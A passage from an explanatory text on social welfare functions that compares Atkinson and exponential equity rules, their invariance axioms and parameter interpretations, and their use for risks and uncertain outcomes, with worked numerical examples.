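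Different concave functions agree on only some comparisons. Trannoy and Weymark (2007), in *Dominance Criteria for Critical-Level Generalized Utilitarianism*, set out the test for agreement, called generalized Lorenz dominance. For a fixed population, one distribution is at least as good as another under every increasing concave g exactly when the total utility of the k worst-off people is at least as high for every k. By this test (2, 5, 8) beats (1, 6, 8), because the running totals are 2, 7 and 15 against 1, 7 and 15. The running totals for (4, 4) and (9, 1) are 4 and 8 against 1 and 10, so evaluators with different concave functions can disagree. We need another axiom to settle such cases.

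### Ratios or differences

Let w(u) be the slope of g at u, the social value of a small gain to someone with utility u. It is positive, and by Pigou-Dalton it falls as u rises.

Under scale invariance, multiplying all utilities by a positive number b leaves the ranking unchanged. The sum of g(bu) must therefore rank distributions in the same order as the sum of g(u). Two sums of this kind agree on every comparison only if one function is a stretched and shifted copy of the other:

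g(bu) = A + B·g(u),

where A and B can depend on b but not on u. Taking slopes gives b·w(bu) = B·w(u). So w(bu)/w(u) is the same for every u, and the relative weight of two people depends only on the ratio of their utilities. If we set w(1) = 1, this becomes

w(bu) = w(b)·w(u).

For instance, if someone with utility 2 has half the weight of someone with utility 1, then someone with utility 4 has a quarter of the weight of someone with utility 1. The continuous solutions are powers, w(u) = u^(−ε). Integrating the slope w gives the Atkinson form, g(u) = u^(1−ε)/(1−ε), or ln u when ε = 1. Pigou-Dalton requires ε to be positive.

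Under translation invariance, adding a number a to everyone's utility leaves the ranking unchanged. The same reasoning gives g(u + a) = A + B·g(u), so w(u + a) = B·w(u), and relative weights depend only on differences. With w(0) = 1, this becomes

w(u + a) = w(u)·w(a).

Now each extra unit of utility cuts the weight by the same proportion. The continuous solutions are w(u) = exp(−κu), so g(u) is −exp(−κu)/κ, or u when κ = 0. This is the exponential form, and Pigou-Dalton requires κ to be positive. Using slopes shortens the algebra, but Blackorby and colleagues solve equations of the same type assuming only that g is continuous and increasing.

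Only the utilitarian sum satisfies both translation invariance and scale invariance. Suppose a person with utility 2 has r times the weight of a person with utility 1. By translation invariance, each further unit of utility multiplies the weight by r, so going from 2 to 4 multiplies it by r². By scale invariance, going from 2 to 4 multiplies the weight by the same factor as going from 1 to 2, which is r. So r² = r, and since weights are positive, r = 1. Everyone therefore has the same weight, and g is linear.

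Blackorby and colleagues credit this theorem to Eric Maskin, who published it in 1978. In their own proof, they mention only the exponential solutions that favour inequality, exp(cu) with positive c. The inequality-averse solutions, with negative c, also satisfy translation invariance, and they fail scale invariance for the same reason.

An egalitarian who accepts continuity, separability, anonymity and Pareto therefore can't accept both invariances.

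### The two forms on a logarithmic scale

Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the match between the two forms that we saw for log income holds for any positive utility. If we apply the exponential EDE to ln u, we get

−(1/κ) ln(mean of exp(−κ ln u)) = −(1/κ) ln(mean of u^(−κ)) = ln[(mean of u^(−κ))^(−1/κ)].

The expression in square brackets is the Atkinson EDE of u with 1 − ε = −κ, so ε = 1 + κ.

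At κ = 0 the exponential form is the mean. Applied to ln u, it is the mean of the logarithms, which corresponds to the Atkinson form with ε = 1. Values of ε between 0 and 1 correspond to negative κ, so an evaluator with ε = 0.5 is averse to inequality in u but favours inequality in ln u.

Whether a ranking counts as Atkinson or exponential depends on the scale used to measure well-being. If Greaves is right that well-being had no precise scale before decision theory supplied one, one person could call a ranking Atkinson and another could call the same ranking exponential. They disagree about more than the name only if there is a fact, or at least an agreed convention, about whether going from 1 to 2 is as big an improvement as going from 2 to 3 or as going from 2 to 4.

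### What the numbers have to mean

One can defend an invariance axiom by arguing that some feature of the utility numbers is arbitrary. If only the unit is arbitrary, as with length, multiplying everyone's utility by the same positive number changes nothing real. If only the zero is arbitrary, as with calendar years, the same is true of adding a constant to everyone's utility. Blackorby and Donaldson (1982) studied both kinds of scale in *Ratio-Scale and Translation-Scale Full Interpersonal Comparability without Domain Restrictions*. Each row below gives the rule that follows from combining an invariance axiom with continuity, Pareto, anonymity and separability. The first two rows also assume Pigou-Dalton.

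| Meaningful in the numbers | Similar scale | Changes that leave the ranking alone | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common zero | Length | Multiplying everyone's utility by the same number | Atkinson |
| A common unit | Calendar years | Adding the same number to everyone's utility | Exponential |
| Neither | Celsius and Fahrenheit | Both of these | Utilitarian sum |

Von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities belong in the last row unless something else fixes their zero or unit. Blackorby and colleagues count this in favour of utilitarianism. To apply a sum of g(u), we must compare gains in g(u) between people, which they think is hard to justify unless g is linear.

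A defender of the Atkinson form can reply that well-being does have a natural zero. Population ethicists often set zero at a neutral life, one that is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. A ratio scale also needs a way to say that one life contains twice as much well-being as another. We can do this for length by laying rods end to end. Nebel's *Extensive measurement in social choice* studies what follows if we can measure welfare in a similar way.

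However, the argument from arbitrary units has a gap, which Amartya Sen pointed out in 1977. Everyone's number can double because we halved the unit or because everyone is better off. It is reasonable to require that a change of unit not affect the ranking, but a real change in welfare might affect it.

Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, suppose that utility is life expectancy in years and that 25 is the lowest level society finds acceptable. If everyone reaches this threshold under both options, the evaluator prefers the one with more total years, and otherwise the one with the higher minimum. So (40, 70) beats (50, 50), by 110 years to 100. If life expectancy then halves, the options become (20, 35) and (25, 25), and the evaluator prefers the second because 20 is below the threshold. But measured in half-years, the new figures are again (40,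 70) and (50, 50). An evaluator who looks only at the numbers would have to rank them as before, although everyone's life is half as long.

Morreau and Weymark's solution is to let the ranking depend on the scale as well as the numbers, so that a minimum of 25 years becomes 50 half-years. The evaluator can then start with any ranking that meets the other axioms, and only has to translate it correctly into other units. Sheriff and Maguire describe such a translation when they advise multiplying κ by 2.2 when converting pounds to kilograms.

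To select the Atkinson form, we therefore need both an arbitrary unit of well-being and the moral claim that doubling everyone's actual well-being shouldn't change any comparison. The exponential form likewise requires the claim that adding the same amount to everyone's well-being shouldn't change any comparison.

### Rescaling each person separately

Suppose we know the zero of each person's utility scale but can't compare Ann's unit with Bob's. Then multiplying only Ann's utilities, or only Bob's, by any positive number must not change the ranking.

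For positive utilities, this leads to a single rule, ranking distributions by the product of utilities. Anonymity makes (b, 1) and (1, b) equally good. If we multiply Ann's utility by a in both, the resulting distributions, (ab, 1) and (a, b), are also equally good. So every distribution is as good as one where Ann has the product of their utilities and Bob has 1, and by Pareto, a higher product is better. For example, (3, 3) is as good as (9, 1). With more people, we repeat the argument one pair at a time.

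Economists call this rule the Nash product, after the mathematician John Nash, who used it in his theory of bargaining. It ranks distributions the same way as the geometric mean, so it is the Atkinson form with ε = 1. The proof doesn't use separability. Weymark and Tsui (1997) show in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities* that, without anonymity, the continuous rankings that satisfy Pareto are products in which each person's utility can have a different positive exponent.

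The same proof leads to utilitarianism if we replace multiplication with addition. Suppose (b, 0) and (0, b) are equally good. If we can compare units but not zeros, adding a to Ann's utility in both keeps them equally good, so (a + b, 0) is as good as (a, b). Blackorby and colleagues prove this version for any number of people using only anonymity and the weaker Pareto principle.

The derivation of the Nash product is not an argument for helping the worse off, because it assumes that we can't compare Ann's unit of utility with Bob's. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether (9, 1) is less equal than (3, 3), or who is worse off in (9, 1). The rule compares proportional gains and losses, so halving Ann's utility to triple Bob's counts as an improvement, even if Bob was already better off by some measure that the numbers don't capture. An egalitarian who likes the product needs to assume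 that utilities are comparable after all, and to explain why ε should be exactly 1.

### Zero and negative utilities

The Nash product is zero whenever anyone's utility is zero. It therefore ranks (5, 0) and (6, 0) equally, although Ann is better off in the second and Bob is no worse off. Weymark and Tsui show that no continuous ranking on non-negative utilities can both satisfy the Pareto principle that a change is better if someone gains and no one loses, and stay the same when each person's utility is rescaled separately. If utilities can also be negative, only dictatorships, where the ranking always follows one person's utility, meet these conditions, even with a weaker Pareto principle that applies only when everyone gains. Nebel (2023), in *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities*, gives a simpler proof of that result.

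When the scale is common to everyone, we can extend power functions below zero, but the resulting rule can favour inequality. Blackorby and colleagues describe a family with g(u) = u^r for positive utilities and −β|u|^r for negative ones, where r and β are positive. With r = 0.5 and β = 1, two people at −9 and −1 have a total of −3 − 1 = −4, and two people at −5 have a total of about −4.47, so the rule prefers the unequal outcome.

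Blackorby and Donaldson found that the only members of the family that are averse to inequality everywhere have r = 1 and β above 1. These rules add up utilities but count negative ones more heavily. With β = 2, (1, 1) scores 2 and (3, −1) scores 1. Yet (9, 1) and (5, 5) both score 10, so the aversion disappears when everyone's utility is positive. The Atkinson form's steady aversion to inequality is therefore available only if utilities are restricted to positive values. The exponential form needs no such restriction, because exp(−κu) is defined for every real number and has the same shape on both sides of zero.

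### Keeping both invariances

Some inequality-averse rules, called generalized Gini rules, satisfy both invariances by giving up separability. Like the rank-weighted rule in the earlier examples, they weight each person's utility only by that person's rank, with larger weights for worse ranks. The EDE is the weighted sum divided by the sum of the weights.

Blackorby and colleagues describe a version with a single parameter δ, in which the i-th best-off person has a weight of i^δ − (i−1)^δ. With δ = 1, everyone has a weight of 1, and the rule is utilitarian. With δ = 2, the weights are 1, 3, 5 and so on, and the ranking corresponds to the usual Gini coefficient. As δ grows, the worst-off person's share of the total weight approaches 1.

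With δ = 2, the EDE of (9, 1) is (1 × 9 + 3 × 1)/4 = 3. Doubling both utilities doubles the EDE to 6, and adding 10 to both raises it to 13, because neither change affects anyone's position. The rule isn't separable because an unaffected person's utility can affect other people's positions.

Wei (2026), in *A Proof for Generalized Egalitarianism*, derives the Gini ranking from a different set of axioms. Wei ranks Lorenz curves, which plot the share of the total that goes to the poorest 10%, the poorest 20% and so on. A curve that is nowhere lower than another must rank at least as high. Averaging each of two curves with the same third curve must not change their ranking, whether we average the shares that each fraction of the population receives or the fractions of the population that receive each share. Wei proves that a complete, continuous and non-trivial ranking that meets these conditions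 must rank curves by the area beneath them, which is equivalent to ranking them by the Gini coefficient.

Wei locates the egalitarian judgment in the condition about higher curves, but the averaging conditions also involve moral judgments. A Gini rule with δ = 3, which puts more emphasis on the bottom of the distribution, satisfies the condition on averages of shares but fails the one on averages of population fractions. An egalitarian who wants that emphasis therefore has a reason to reject the condition on population fractions. Since Lorenz curves record only shares, Wei's theorem doesn't determine how to trade equality against the total.

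Another option is to give up continuity, as the leximin rule does. It compares the worst-off person in each distribution, then the next worst-off if there is a tie, and so on. It uses only the order of utilities, so it satisfies both invariances. It is also separable and satisfies Pigou-Dalton. But it ranks (2, 1000) above (2, 2), and (2, 2) above (1.999, 1000), so a loss of 0.001 to one person outweighs a gain of 998 to another.

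Blackorby and colleagues report a theorem by Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers that drops continuity. If we keep anonymity, Pareto, separability and both invariances, and add a mild condition against favouring inequality, the ranking must either be leximin or follow total utility whenever the totals differ. A ranking of the second kind can satisfy Pigou-Dalton by using equality to break ties, but it never places a more equal distribution above one with a higher total.

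### Equal percentage raises

Kolm objected to scale invariance in 1976 with an example that Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026) quote in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*. In May 1968 a student revolt in France led to a general strike, which ended with the Grenelle agreements and a 13% pay rise for everyone. Labourers on £80 a month got about £10 more, and executives on £800 got about £100 more. The radicals "felt bitter and cheated", because they thought this had greatly increased inequality. The gap had grown from £720 to about £810, though executives still earned ten times as much as labourers.

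Most inequality statistics follow the relative view. Allègre points out in *Are our inequality indicators biased?* that the Gini coefficient, the share of the richest 10% and the ratio between high and low incomes all stay the same if we multiply every income by ten. *Measuring Economic Inequalities*, a survey of the field, distinguishes relative indices from absolute ones and derives both the Atkinson-Kolm-Sen and the Kolm-Pollak families of indices.

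The relative view looks better when everyone gets the same cash raise. Suppose the labourer and the executive each receive another £10,000 a month, bringing them to £10,080 and £10,800. The gap is still £720, so inequality is unchanged by an absolute measure. But the executive used to earn ten times as much as the labourer and now earns only 7% more, so most of the inequality seems to have gone. Someone persuaded by both examples will want a measure between the absolute and the relative, on which equal percentage raises increase inequality and equal cash raises reduce it.

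Both examples are about income and don't carry over directly to utility. If utility is the logarithm of income, a 13% raise adds about 0.12 to everyone's utility. The exponential form, applied to these utilities, treats the raise as an equal gain for everyone, so Kolm's radicals couldn't use it to express their complaint. Kolm's example supports the exponential form for incomes, but whether it does so for well-being depends on how income and well-being are related.

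### Aversion that changes with total welfare

Scale invariance also prevents an evaluator from caring more about inequality in a poor society than in a rich one, or the reverse. Echenique and colleagues reject the axiom for this reason. Their main example is medical triage. Hospitals normally prioritize the sickest patients, but in a disaster many switch to saving as many lives as they can.

They split scale invariance into two conditions. Increasing inequality aversion means that if an unequal distribution is better than an equal one, it remains better when we shrink all utilities in proportion. Decreasing inequality aversion means that it remains better when we enlarge them in proportion. The exponential form satisfies the first condition, because halving everyone's utility has the same effect on its comparisons as halving κ.

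A simple switch between rules can be inconsistent. Suppose there is one ventilator and two patients, a frail one with a 10% chance of survival and a stronger one with a 50% chance, and the ventilator doubles the chance of whoever gets it. The doctors measure welfare by the average chance in a crisis and by the lowest chance in normal times, and they define a crisis as welfare below 0.4. If they use the crisis rule, they treat the stronger patient and welfare is 0.55, which is not a crisis. If they use the normal rule, they treat the frail patient and welfare is 0.2, which is a crisis.

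Echenique and colleagues avoid this by making the rule depend on the same level of welfare that it produces. In their ventilator model, welfare v is the solution to

v = (1 − ρ(v)) × average + ρ(v) × lowest,

where the weight on the worst-off patient, ρ(v), rises with v. In the simplest case ρ(v) = v, which gives v = average/(1 + average − lowest).

Suppose there are ventilators for half of a large group of patients with the same survival chances as before. If 10% of the patients are frail, treating them first gives welfare of 0.456, and treating the stronger patients first gives 0.441. If 30% are frail, the figures are 0.389 and 0.412, so treating the stronger patients first is better. The best policy changes once the frail share passes 18.75%.

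With a fixed ρ, the doctors would also stop putting frail patients first once there were enough of them, because helping them all would lead to too many deaths. With welfare-dependent aversion, the switching point depends on the supply of ventilators. It is 15% when there are ventilators for a fifth of the patients and about 21% when there are ventilators for 70%. With a fixed ρ, it would be the same in both cases.

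For incomes, Echenique and colleagues suggest the opposite pattern may be more plausible. Someone might prefer two incomes of $50,000 to incomes of $95,000 and $25,000, because $25,000 is close to poverty. If all these incomes doubled, the same person might prefer $190,000 and $50,000 to two incomes of $100,000. No scale-invariant rule allows both preferences. Neither does the exponential form, because its aversion to proportional inequality rises as incomes rise.

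Their general rule, the Fan social welfare function, allows either pattern. It applies the least favourable weights on people from a set that grows or shrinks as welfare rises. This generally violates separability, because an unaffected person's welfare level contributes to total welfare and can therefore change the weights on everyone else.

A function can reverse its ranking in the income example and still be continuous, separable and averse to inequality at every level. One such function is the sum of y + 500 ln y across people, where y is income in thousands of dollars. The two incomes of $50,000 score 4,012 against 4,006 for the unequal pair, but when all the incomes double, the unequal pair scores higher, at 4,820 against 4,805. This function belongs to neither the Atkinson nor the exponential family.

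## How much of the average does each function give up for equality?

The axioms that select the Atkinson and exponential forms do not determine the values of ε and κ. It is hard to tell from a value such as ε = 2 how much an evaluator would give up for equality, so economists translate the parameters into trade-offs between people.

### Leaky transfers

Under the Atkinson form, a small gain to the poorer of two people is worth (richer utility ÷ poorer utility)^ε times as much as the same gain to the richer one. Under the exponential form, the multiple is exp(κ × (richer utility − poorer utility)). For utilities of 9 and 1, the Atkinson multiple is 9 at ε = 1, and the exponential multiple is exp(2), or about 7.4, at κ = 0.25.

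The economist Arthur Okun pictured redistribution as carrying money from rich to poor in a leaky bucket. If a gain to the poorer person is worth nine times as much as the same gain to the richer person, a small transfer is worthwhile as long as less than about 89% of it leaks away. The largest acceptable leak is 1 − (poorer ÷ richer)^ε for the Atkinson form and 1 − exp(−κ × gap) for the exponential form. When the donor is twice as well off as the recipient, the acceptable leak under the Atkinson form is 50% at ε = 1, 75% at ε = 2 and 87.5% at ε = 3. Under the exponential form, it also depends on the size of the gap between them. At κ = 0.25, it is 22% if their utilities are 2 and 1, but 92% if they are 20 and 10.

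These percentages apply only to very small transfers, because the two people's weights converge as the gap closes. An evaluator with ε = 1 is indifferent between (9, 1) and (3, 3). Moving from the first to the second takes 6 from the richer person and gives 2 to the poorer, so two thirds of the transfer is lost, compared with 89% for a very small transfer.

Fleurbaey and Zambrano warn that this can mislead people who are choosing a value of ε. Wasting 75% of a transfer sounds extreme, but ε = 2 is also the smallest value that satisfies the milder-sounding principle that cutting a richer person's income by some percentage and raising a poorer person's by the same percentage is an improvement, as long as their order stays the same. For example, a 10% change turns incomes of 20 and 10 into 18 and 11. This is a change for the worse at ε = 1, because the product of incomes falls from 200 to 198,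 but an improvement at ε = 2, because the sum of the reciprocals falls from 0.150 to 0.146. If the percentages are of final incomes instead, ε = 1 is enough. Dubois (2016), in *A note on the normative content of the Atkinson inequality aversion parameter*, gives necessary and sufficient conditions for Atkinson functions to satisfy principles of this kind.

### Doubling and adding

We can also compare the EDE with the mean. The table uses ε = 1 and κ = 0.25.

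| | (9, 1) | Doubled: (18, 2) | Ten added: (19, 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Atkinson EDE | 3 | 6 | 14.46 |
| Share of the mean given up | 40% | 40% | 3.6% |
| Exponential EDE | 3.26 | 4.70 | 13.26 |
| Amount given up per person | 1.74 | 5.30 | 1.74 |

Maguire and Sheriff (2011), in *Comparing Distributions of Environmental Outcomes for Regulatory Environmental Justice Analysis*, interpret an inequality index as how much of the average society would give up to have the rest shared equally. A relative index, such as Atkinson's, expresses this as a percentage of the average, while an absolute index, such as the exponential one, expresses it as an amount per person.

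Some analysts publish an inequality index next to the mean so that readers can weigh the two for themselves. Sheriff and Maguire object that this doesn't avoid a value judgment. Anyone who puts the inequality of (9, 1) at 40% has already accepted that 3 each, which is 40% below the mean of 5, would be just as good.

Doubling both utilities raises the mean by 5 but the exponential EDE by only 1.44. A very well-off person's term, exp(−κu), is already close to zero and can't go below it, so further gains to that person barely raise the EDE. With two people, the exponential EDE never exceeds the lower utility by more than ln 2/κ, which is 2.77 here. The EDE of (1000, 2) is therefore 4.77, while the geometric mean, which has no such limit, is 44.7.

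### When inequality is small

If people's utilities are close together, the amount given up is roughly proportional to the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Write m for the mean, V for the variance and g for the function that the evaluator applies to each utility before adding. Expanding g around m gives

mean of g(u) ≈ g(m) + g″(m) × V/2,

because deviations above and below the mean cancel in the first-order term. If the EDE is m − c, then g(m − c) ≈ g(m) − c × g′(m). These two quantities must be equal, so

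c ≈ −(g″(m)/g′(m)) × V/2.

The ratio −g″(m)/g′(m) is ε/m for the Atkinson form and κ for the exponential form. Therefore

Atkinson EDE ≈ m − (ε/2) × V/m

Exponential EDE ≈ m − (κ/2) × V.

The same expansion gives the amount a risk-averse person would pay to avoid a small gamble. *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) traces Atkinson's choice of function to the literature on risk aversion at the time.

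For (19, 11), which has a variance of 16, the Atkinson approximation gives 14.47, compared with an exact value of 14.46. The exponential approximation gives 13, compared with an exact value of 13.26. The exponential approximation is exact when utilities are normally distributed. Otherwise, it is reliable only when κ times a typical deviation from the mean is well below 1. For (18, 2), the exponential approximation gives 2 instead of 4.70, and for (36, 4) it gives −12, even though the lowest utility is 4.

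At ε = 2, the share of the mean given up is approximately V/m², the squared coefficient of variation. *The arithmetic-harmonic inequality index* (2026) recommends this value of ε partly because the exact Atkinson index is closely related to that statistic but always stays below 1. For two people, the index and the statistic are equal, and both are 0.64 for (9, 1). If 20% of people have utility 9 and 80% have 1, the exact index is 0.53, but the squared coefficient of variation is 1.51, which would mean giving up more than the entire mean.

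### Approaching the worst-off person

As ε or κ grows, the worst-off person's term dominates and the EDE approaches the lowest utility. For (9, 1), the EDE is 1.08 at ε = 10 and 1.07 at κ = 10. The limit is Rawls's maximin. At any finite value, both forms still count a gain to the better-off person as an improvement, so they rank (10, 1) above (9, 1), whereas maximin ranks the two equally.

For harms, the EDE instead rises from the mean towards the maximum. In *A Scalable Optimization Approach for Equitable Facility Location*, Horton, Logan and colleagues (2024) calculate exponential EDEs for the distances four residents travel. If three travel no distance and the fourth travels 400, the mean is 100. The EDE is 143 when the aversion parameter has a size of 1, 191 when it is 2 and 389 when it is 50.

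### Zeros, negative numbers and units

Like the Nash product, the Atkinson EDE for any ε of 1 or more is zero whenever anyone has a utility of zero. It is also very sensitive to utilities close to zero. If 999 people have utility 10 and one person has 0.01, the EDE at ε = 2 is 5.0. If that one person has 0.001 instead, it is 0.91. An egalitarian may want to give this person strong priority, but in a survey a difference of 0.009 could easily be measurement error. The exponential EDE at κ = 0.25 is 9.96 in both cases. The Atkinson EDE's sensitivity also affects estimation. *Debiased Machine Learning U-statistics* (2022) requires the average of u^(−2ε) to be finite, which limits how many values can lie near zero and becomes stricter as ε rises.

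With negative utilities, the Atkinson formula is either undefined or gives perverse results. It can favour inequality, as some of the power functions in the previous section do. At ε = 2, it also gives (9, −1) an EDE of −2.25, which is lower than either person's utility.

The exponential form avoids these problems, but κ has to change with the unit of utility. At κ = 0.25, (9, 1) is better than (3.1, 3.1), because its EDE of 3.26 exceeds 3.1. If we measure the same utilities in units half the size and leave κ alone, they become (18, 2) and (6.2, 6.2), and the equal distribution is better, because the unequal one has an EDE of 4.70.

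To get a parameter that doesn't depend on the unit, Sheriff and Maguire start from a value of ε and set κ = ε × (sum of outcomes) ÷ (sum of squared outcomes). This makes κ times each person's outcome as close as possible to ε, by least squares, but the fit can be loose. For (9, 1) and ε = 1, the formula gives κ = 0.12 and an exponential EDE of 4.06, against an Atkinson EDE of 3. Squaring gives the larger outcome most of the weight, so the fit is good for the person with 9 and poor for the person with 1.

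Horton and colleagues use the same conversion, and in their examples they recalculate κ for each set of distances. Its size is 0.0025 for residents who travel 0, 0, 0 and 400, and 0.005 for another group who travel 0, 0, 200 and 200. At an aversion of 1, the EDEs are 143 and 124, but they don't reflect a single evaluator's judgment because κ differs between the groups. If κ has a size of 0.005 for both groups, the EDEs are 191 and 124. Sheriff and Maguire advise analysts to calculate κ once, from all the options together. Horton and colleagues also hold κ fixed within each run of their model when they choose where to put facilities.

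### Risks of death and chances of survival

Analysts who apply these functions to health must decide whether to measure a harm or the corresponding good. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* cautions against simply reusing income measures, because a risk must lie between 0 and 1 and people can't transfer risk to each other as they can income.

Suppose two people have death risks of 1% and 2%. One risk is twice the other, but the chances of survival, 99% and 98%, are almost the same. With an aversion of 1, the relative index is 5.4% for the risks, using the version of the Atkinson formula for harms, and about 0.001% for the chances of survival. Maguire and Sheriff warn that an index calculated from the complement of a small risk may be smaller than the rounding error, and compare this to income inequality among billionaires.

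The two descriptions can also lead to opposite decisions. Compare those risks with a policy that gives both people a risk of 1.55%, which is slightly higher on average but equal:

| | Risks of 1% and 2% | Risks of 1.55% each | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atkinson EDE of risk | 1.581% | 1.550% | Equal risks |
| Atkinson EDE of survival | 98.499% | 98.450% | Unequal risks |
| Exponential EDE of risk | 1.562% | 1.550% | Equal risks |
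| Exponential EDE of survival | 98.438% | 98.450% | Equal risks |

The exponential rows use κ = 0.5 per percentage point, with its sign reversed for risk. An Atkinson evaluator who looks at survival would need an ε of about 40 to prefer equal risks.

Sheriff and Maguire say that an EDE has the mirror property if the EDE of risk and the EDE of survival always add to 100%. They prove that the exponential EDE has this property and the Atkinson EDE does not. If someone's risk is x, their chance of survival is 1 − x, and exp(−κ(1 − x)) equals exp(−κ) × exp(κx). The factor exp(−κ) is the same for everyone, so the survival calculation is the risk calculation with a constant added.

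Their proof for the Atkinson form assumes that a single function of survival must work for every upper limit. With the limit fixed at 100%, an analyst could define the EDE of survival as 100% minus the Atkinson EDE of risk and would never get conflicting rankings. But this is not an Atkinson function of survival, and the analyst still has to explain why ratios of risks matter when ratios of survival chances don't.

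Relative measures of risk have another odd consequence, which Sheriff and Maguire take from the risk analyst Louis Cox. Under these measures, risks of 0.1% and 0.02% are as unequal as risks of 100% and 20%, although in the second case one person is certain to die. An absolute measure treats the second case as far more unequal.

### How much one person can lose for another's gain

Fleurbaey and Zambrano propose a different way to interpret ε and κ. Suppose Ana and Ben have the same income, and a policy could make Ben richer without limit at Ana's expense. Ana's "protected income", as they call it, is the level below which her income cannot fall without reducing social welfare, however much Ben gains.

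At ε = 2, social welfare is the sum of −1/income. If Ana and Ben both start with y, the total is −2/y. As Ben's income grows, his term approaches zero, so Ana's term can fall toward −2/y without lowering the total, which means her income can fall toward y/2. In general, when ε is above 1, her income can't fall below 2^(1/(1−ε)) × y without lowering welfare. At ε = 3, that limit is about 71% of y. If ε is 1 or less, Ben's term can grow without limit, so no part of Ana's income is protected.

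With the exponential form, Ana can lose at most ln 2/κ. If κ is 0.0001 per dollar, that is about $6,900. Her protected income then depends on where she starts:

| | Both start with $5,000 | Both start with $50,000 | Both start with $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atkinson, ε ≤ 1 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Atkinson, ε = 2 | $2,500 | $25,000 | $250,000 |
| Atkinson, ε = 3 | $3,500 | $35,400 | $353,600 |
| Exponential, κ = 0.0001 | $0 | $43,100 | $493,100 |

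Fleurbaey and Zambrano regard the exponential form's failure to protect the poorest as a serious disadvantage, though they note that a higher κ shrinks the range of incomes affected. The objection depends on income having a floor at zero. On a utility scale with no floor, the exponential form gives everyone the same protection against losses.

They also argue that values of ε at or below 1, which are common in applied work, are hard to defend. The US Census Bureau often reports Atkinson indices for 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, although it uses them to describe inequality, not to choose policies. The argument is strongest against the lower values. If Ana and Ben both start with $50,000, ε = 0.5 would allow Ana to lose everything if Ben's income rose to $200,000. With ε = 1, Ben would need $2.5 billion to offset Ana's income falling to $1. Someone could find ε = 1 reasonable for ordinary policies but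 doubt that it applies to such extreme cases. A utilitarian who takes utility to be the logarithm of income ranks income distributions the same way as ε = 1, and so is committed to the same trade-off.

Fleurbaey and Zambrano expect people to choose higher values of ε when they think about Ana's sacrifice than when they think about leaky buckets. People dislike losses, and the visible loss is Ana's in the first case and the waste from redistribution in the second. Fleurbaey and Zambrano recommend that surveys of inequality aversion include both questions.

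Ana is less protected when more people benefit. If two others can become rich without limit, she keeps only a third of her income at ε = 2, and her greatest loss under the exponential form rises to ln 3/κ. With 99 beneficiaries, she keeps 1% at ε = 2, or $500 out of $50,000, while under the exponential form with κ = 0.0001 she could lose about $46,100 and keep $3,900.

Ana and Ben have the same protected income even if they start with different incomes, because it depends only on the EDE. For incomes of 9 and 1 at ε = 2, the EDE is 1.8 and the protected income is half of that, 0.9. The poorer person can therefore lose at most 10% of their income for the richer person's sake, while the richer person can lose up to 90% for the poorer person's.

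Neither family protects a larger share of income for people who start out poorer. Fleurbaey and Zambrano therefore propose a third family, which applies a power function to ln(y/c), where y is a person's income and c is a minimum income that the evaluator chooses. One member of this family sets protected income at the geometric mean of y and c. With c at $10,000, someone who starts with $14,400 keeps at least $12,000, or 83%, and someone with $90,000 keeps at least $30,000, or 33%. The function is defined only for incomes above c, so an evaluator can't use it to compare policies that leave anyone below the minimum.

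## Does it matter whether risk or people are averaged first?

When a policy's results depend on chance, an evaluator has to average twice, once over the possible states of the world and once over people. The order makes no difference to a utilitarian, but for anyone averse to inequality it can reverse the choice between two policies, even if ε or κ stays the same.

The names "ex ante" and "ex post" are a little misleading. Both kinds of evaluator use probabilities and choose before anyone knows which state will occur, as Adler and Sanchirico point out. They think "expected individual well-being" and "expected social welfare" would be better names, but they keep the standard ones.

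### Three rules

As before, g is the increasing, concave function that the evaluator applies to each utility, such as ln u for the Atkinson form with ε = 1, and g⁻¹ reverses it. Write E for the probability-weighted average over states, and "mean" for the average over people. The three rules are:

Ex ante: g⁻¹(mean of g(E[u]))

Expected EDE: E[g⁻¹(mean of g(u))]

Additive ex post: E[sum of g(u)]

An ex-ante evaluator calculates each person's expected utility and then takes the EDE of those figures. The expected-EDE rule takes the EDE of each final outcome and then averages over the states. The additive rule averages the sums of g(u) over the states without first converting them back into utility. Its score can be compared with the others after dividing by the number of people and then applying g⁻¹. The result, g⁻¹(E[mean of g(u)]), is the utility level that would be just as good if everyone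 had it for certain.

There are two ex-post rules but only one ex-ante rule because of when the evaluator averages over states. An ex-ante evaluator averages before applying the social welfare function, so the EDE and the sum rank prospects in the same order. An ex-post evaluator applies the function in each state and then averages the results. As Adler and Sanchirico note, the ranking by these averages is sure to stay the same only when every score is shifted by a constant or multiplied by a positive constant. Converting a sum into an EDE can change the ranking because g⁻¹ is curved.

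All three rules assume that one prospect is better for a person than another exactly when it gives that person higher expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) calls this assumption Bernoulli. Anyone who agrees with Sen that well-being and von Neumann-Morgenstern utility can differ may reject it.

### Four policies and a coin

Suppose that society consists of two groups of equal size, A and B, and that a fair coin determines which state occurs. The government can choose among four policies, with A's utility listed first:

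| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed gap | (9, 1) | (9, 1) |
| Coin flip | (9, 1) | (1, 9) |
| Shared risk | (9, 9) | (1, 1) |
| Safe equality | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |

With ε = 1, the policies have these values:

| | Fixed gap | Coin flip | Shared risk | Safe equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Expected EDE | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Additive ex post, as an equivalent level | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
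| Utilitarian | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Under the coin flip, each group's expected outcome is 5, so the ex-ante value is 5. Both final outcomes have an EDE of 3, so the expected EDE is 3.

The two ex-post rules give different values when risk is shared. Everyone is equal whichever way the coin lands, so the EDE is 9 on heads and 1 on tails, which average to 5. Under the additive rule, the evaluator averages logarithms instead. The mean logarithm is 2.20 on heads and 0 on tails, which average to 1.10, and exp(1.10) is 3.

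The four rules all produce different rankings. The coin flip and shared risk tie for first under the ex-ante rule, while shared risk comes first and safe equality second under expected EDE. Safe equality comes first under the additive rule but last under the utilitarian rule.

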